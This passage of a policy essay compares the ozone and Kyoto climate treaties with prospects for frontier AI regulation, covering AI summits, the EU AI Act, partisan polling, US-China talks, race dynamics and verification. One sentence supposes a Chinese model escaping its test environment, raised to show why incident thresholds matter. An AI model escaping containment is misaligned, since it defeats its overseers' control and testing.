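The Senate also approved the first climate treaty, in 1992, but that treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Before negotiators met in Kyoto in 1997 to add them, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution opposed any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy.

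The Kyoto Protocol set limits for rich countries and none for China or India. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The Byrd-Hagel vote was unanimous across both parties, but it made international regulation less likely.

Negotiators designed the 2015 Paris Agreement so that Obama could join without a Senate vote. Each country chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved.

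Cost explains much of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates from around the time of each agreement (included in the table below). For the United States, the benefits of cutting CFCs would have far exceeded the costs even if no other country had cut them. But economists expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost the country much more than it would gain, because the protocol would barely have slowed warming. More recent estimates of climate damage are generally higher, so the benefit figure for Kyoto is probably too low.

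| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion | Small for safety plans and incident reports, possibly very large for a slowdown |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | About $3.6 trillion | $12 billion | No reliable estimate |
| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays, in development for other uses | Few cheap replacements for fossil fuels | The same model after more testing, at the price of delay |
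| Industry position | Main American producers in favor by 1986 | Mostly opposed | Divided |
| Treatment of rivals | Trade limits on countries that stayed out | No limits on China or India | Undecided |

Bipartisan support for the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, continued after the 1980s, when the parties got along better. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, for the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to a group of gases that warm the climate. American manufacturers had developed replacements and wanted to sell them, and Trump had already signed a domestic law in 2020 that phased the gases down. Before approving the amendment, senators voted 96 to 0 to declare that China should not be treated as a developing country under the protocol.

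A Republican Senate also approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, three months before the Byrd-Hagel vote. The convention lets foreign inspectors into private chemical plants, but the chemical industry supported it and the same rules applied to rivals.

A shared duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents looks more like the ozone case. It would cost a handful of companies fairly little, and they already have similar duties in American states. They could eventually want the same rules for foreign competitors, as CFC producers did, though so far they have put more effort into escaping state laws. An agreement to slow the training of new models would look more like Kyoto, and senators would almost certainly insist that China slow down too.

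### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. None produced a binding agreement.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, England, November 2023 | Declaration on risks from frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on severe risks, and safety pledges from 16 companies | Signed | Did not sign the ministers' statement |
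| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu promised to publish safety frameworks. The American state laws later required large developers to publish them. The companies could make their pledges without a vote in any legislature, and a new president could not cancel them.

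The Paris summit was mostly about economic opportunity. About 60 countries signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he attacked "hand-wringing about safety" and called for international rules that encourage AI. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, saying the statement did too little to clarify global governance or address national security.

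A year later, more than 80 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration asked little of them, which made it easy to sign. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. That month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

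The change from Biden to Trump explains some of this. Biden's administration sponsored a UN resolution on AI that all 193 members supported, and it signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, though it sought exemptions for private companies. The United States has not ratified that treaty. As Kraus notes, Trump's administration told the renamed American testing institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz suspected that "safety" was a cover for progressive social policy, and some international documents reinforced that suspicion. The Group of Seven's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, for example, covered misinformation and diversity along with biological threats.

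But other governments were losing interest before Trump returned. France had proposed extending the EU's AI law to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to argue that developers of those models should regulate themselves. By then France had Mistral, an AI startup that had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

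### Whether Europe still leads

The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and it became law in August 2024. Since then, European governments have become less enthusiastic about regulating AI. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a plan to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the act's rollout. The Trump administration also lobbied against the act.

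The largest delay affects the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but European lawmakers have postponed most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The technical standards weren't ready, and companies complained that the rules would leave Europe further behind.

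The duties on developers of the most capable models kept their original dates, so the change is not a retreat from AI safety in general, though news coverage often treats it as one. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply by default to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

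On paper, Europe still has the strictest rules in force for frontier developers, including American ones that sell there. Most of the large American developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It is less clear whether the Commission will enforce the rules. A large fine on an American company could bring retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules and called earlier EU fines "a form of taxation".

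Europe's rules bind American companies without a vote in the US Senate. But they can make a federal safety law harder to pass, because a Republican senator may see a bill that resembles the EU act as foreign regulation, even if it was modeled on California's law.

### Whether the party divide is mainly American

In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% of American voters wanted to coordinate AI policy with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently, Balara reports. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, six in ten Republicans favored acting alone, and independents split evenly. But the parties were only six points apart on whether protecting the public should come before innovation.

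The parties also trust different regulators. Anderson and Bishop describe a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 2025:

| Attitude to AI regulator | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| Trust the European Union to do so | 54% | 33% |
| Distrust China's ability to do so | 73% | 81% |

Democrats trusted the EU more than their own government, though Trump had just taken office and many surely had him in mind. Distrust of China was high in both parties. Voters might still support a deal with China, since people often sign agreements with those they distrust, but they would probably want a way to check that China was keeping its word.

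*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 and found no link between ideology and support for regulating AI. This is some of the best evidence that AI regulation need not divide left from right. Average support on a seven-point scale was 5.4 in the United States, 5.6 in China and 4.8 in India, the least supportive country.

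The result is weaker evidence about American parties than it seems. The researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, but many American Republicans disagree with Democrats more over immigration or religion than over public ownership. Pooling data from the seven countries could also hide a divide in one of them. Measuring support for "regulation" in general leaves out the subjects on which American parties differ most.

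The study is less encouraging about international rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred them to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. The American result fits the Fox News poll, because opposite preferences among Democrats and Republicans would average out to no clear preference. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, which may be the easiest place to start.

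There is some evidence of political division elsewhere. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI was strongly related to whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and whether they intended to vote left or right. The statistical model assumed that political leanings could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so it can't show which came first.

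Voters outside the United States may divide over AI, but a change of governing party seems to affect policy less there. Britain's Conservatives hosted the Bletchley summit. Labour replaced them in 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, then kept delaying the legislation and declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. It also renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. France reversed its position on general-purpose models without changing presidents. In both countries, the wish to attract AI companies seems to matter more than whether the left or the right governs.

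Parties in other countries also disagree about AI safety regulation, but the American divide has larger consequences. One American election can reverse an executive agreement, whereas the EU AI Act has survived changes of government in several member countries because no single government can repeal it. The United States is unusual in combining two evenly matched parties, a two-thirds Senate vote for treaties, and a president who can withdraw from agreements unilaterally.

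### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most important talks now take place outside the summits. Biden and Xi sent officials to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. Before the second meeting, which was in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi apparently disagreed, since The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them.

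Two days later the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) said that the Chinese statement was light on details and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

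On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful to both, but The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, if a Chinese model escaped its test environment but damaged nothing, China could honestly decide that this wasn't serious enough to mention.

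Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". That was a change from September, though a vague one, and on the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation.

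Bessent described the main result as an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may begin without a human, which would allow AI to choose targets in smaller operations or after a war had begun. Neither version places any duty on companies that train models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

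These promises have little substance, but a Republican president made them. Republican senators will find it harder to call any AI agreement with China naive when Trump has praised one. Democratic voters already tend to favor coordination. Trump has so far shown no sign of wanting a treaty with Xi, but if he did, he might get the 67 Senate votes he needed more easily than a Democratic president would, much as Reagan won a 93 to 5 vote in 1988 for a missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

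### China as a reason against restraint

The most common objection to American safety rules is that China would use the delay to catch up. Bessent made a version of this argument in November, when he said keeping the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If a less cautious government reached the most powerful systems first, American caution could make the world less safe.

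The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule delays AI development. Reporting an incident within 72 hours delays nothing. The 90-day suspension that the FRONTIER Act would allow could matter if the American lead were only a few months, but officials could order one only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The argument is strongest against a general pause by one country and weakest against the laws that states have passed, and many voters seem to draw the same distinction.

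The objection also assumes that each side would race no matter what the other did. To use invented numbers, suppose a government rates possible outcomes from 0 to 10.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 7 | 1 |
| We race | 10 | 4 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a 4, though each would prefer the 7 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and escaping it takes inspections and penalties. If leaders became convinced that a winner could lose control of its own AI, they might value winning the race at only a 6. Each side would then hold back if it expected the other to do the same, and race otherwise.

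An incident channel and shared testing methods can help governments that want to hold back but doubt each other, but they do little to stop a government that would cheat if it could. Xi's public support for safeguards is weak evidence about which kind of government China has, because a country that is behind in AI would want the country ahead to slow down either way.

### China as a reason for a deal

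The same rivalry can support a mutual agreement, which would answer the Engagious focus groups' complaint that American rules bind only Americans. Senators made similar demands in the Byrd-Hagel resolution and in their 96 to 0 vote on China in 2022.

The main difficulty with an international agreement is verifying that each country complies. The 1987 missile treaty worked because inspectors could count missiles and watch factories. Large data centers are visible from space and use huge amounts of electricity, so countries could probably detect each other's very large training projects. They would find it much harder to see what a data center was training, or whether someone had copied a finished model. A promise to test every model before release would be easier to check if both sides had to publish the results, though a developer could still falsify them or use an untested model in secret.

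Export controls are easier because they don't need China's agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, majorities in both parties supported them, with more support among Republicans. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the administration tightened limits on advanced chips, including Chinese companies' use of them in overseas data centers. Xi still discussed guardrails at the meeting, so chip controls don't seem to rule out talks.

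Controls on chips can slow a rival, but they do not make American models safer. The longer lead could give American developers time to be careful, though they might still be careless. Supporters of safety rules can reasonably argue for both policies together, because a country that restricts its rival's chips has time for more testing at home.

Congress could also link its rules to China's. A law could require safety frameworks and incident reports immediately, and require longer delays before release only if the president certified that China had accepted comparable limits. The frameworks and reports would put little burden on developers, and the condition on delays would meet the Senate's old condition about rivals. But the link would give Beijing a say in how strict American rules became. Many of the dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a virus, would also justify some precautions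 whatever China did.
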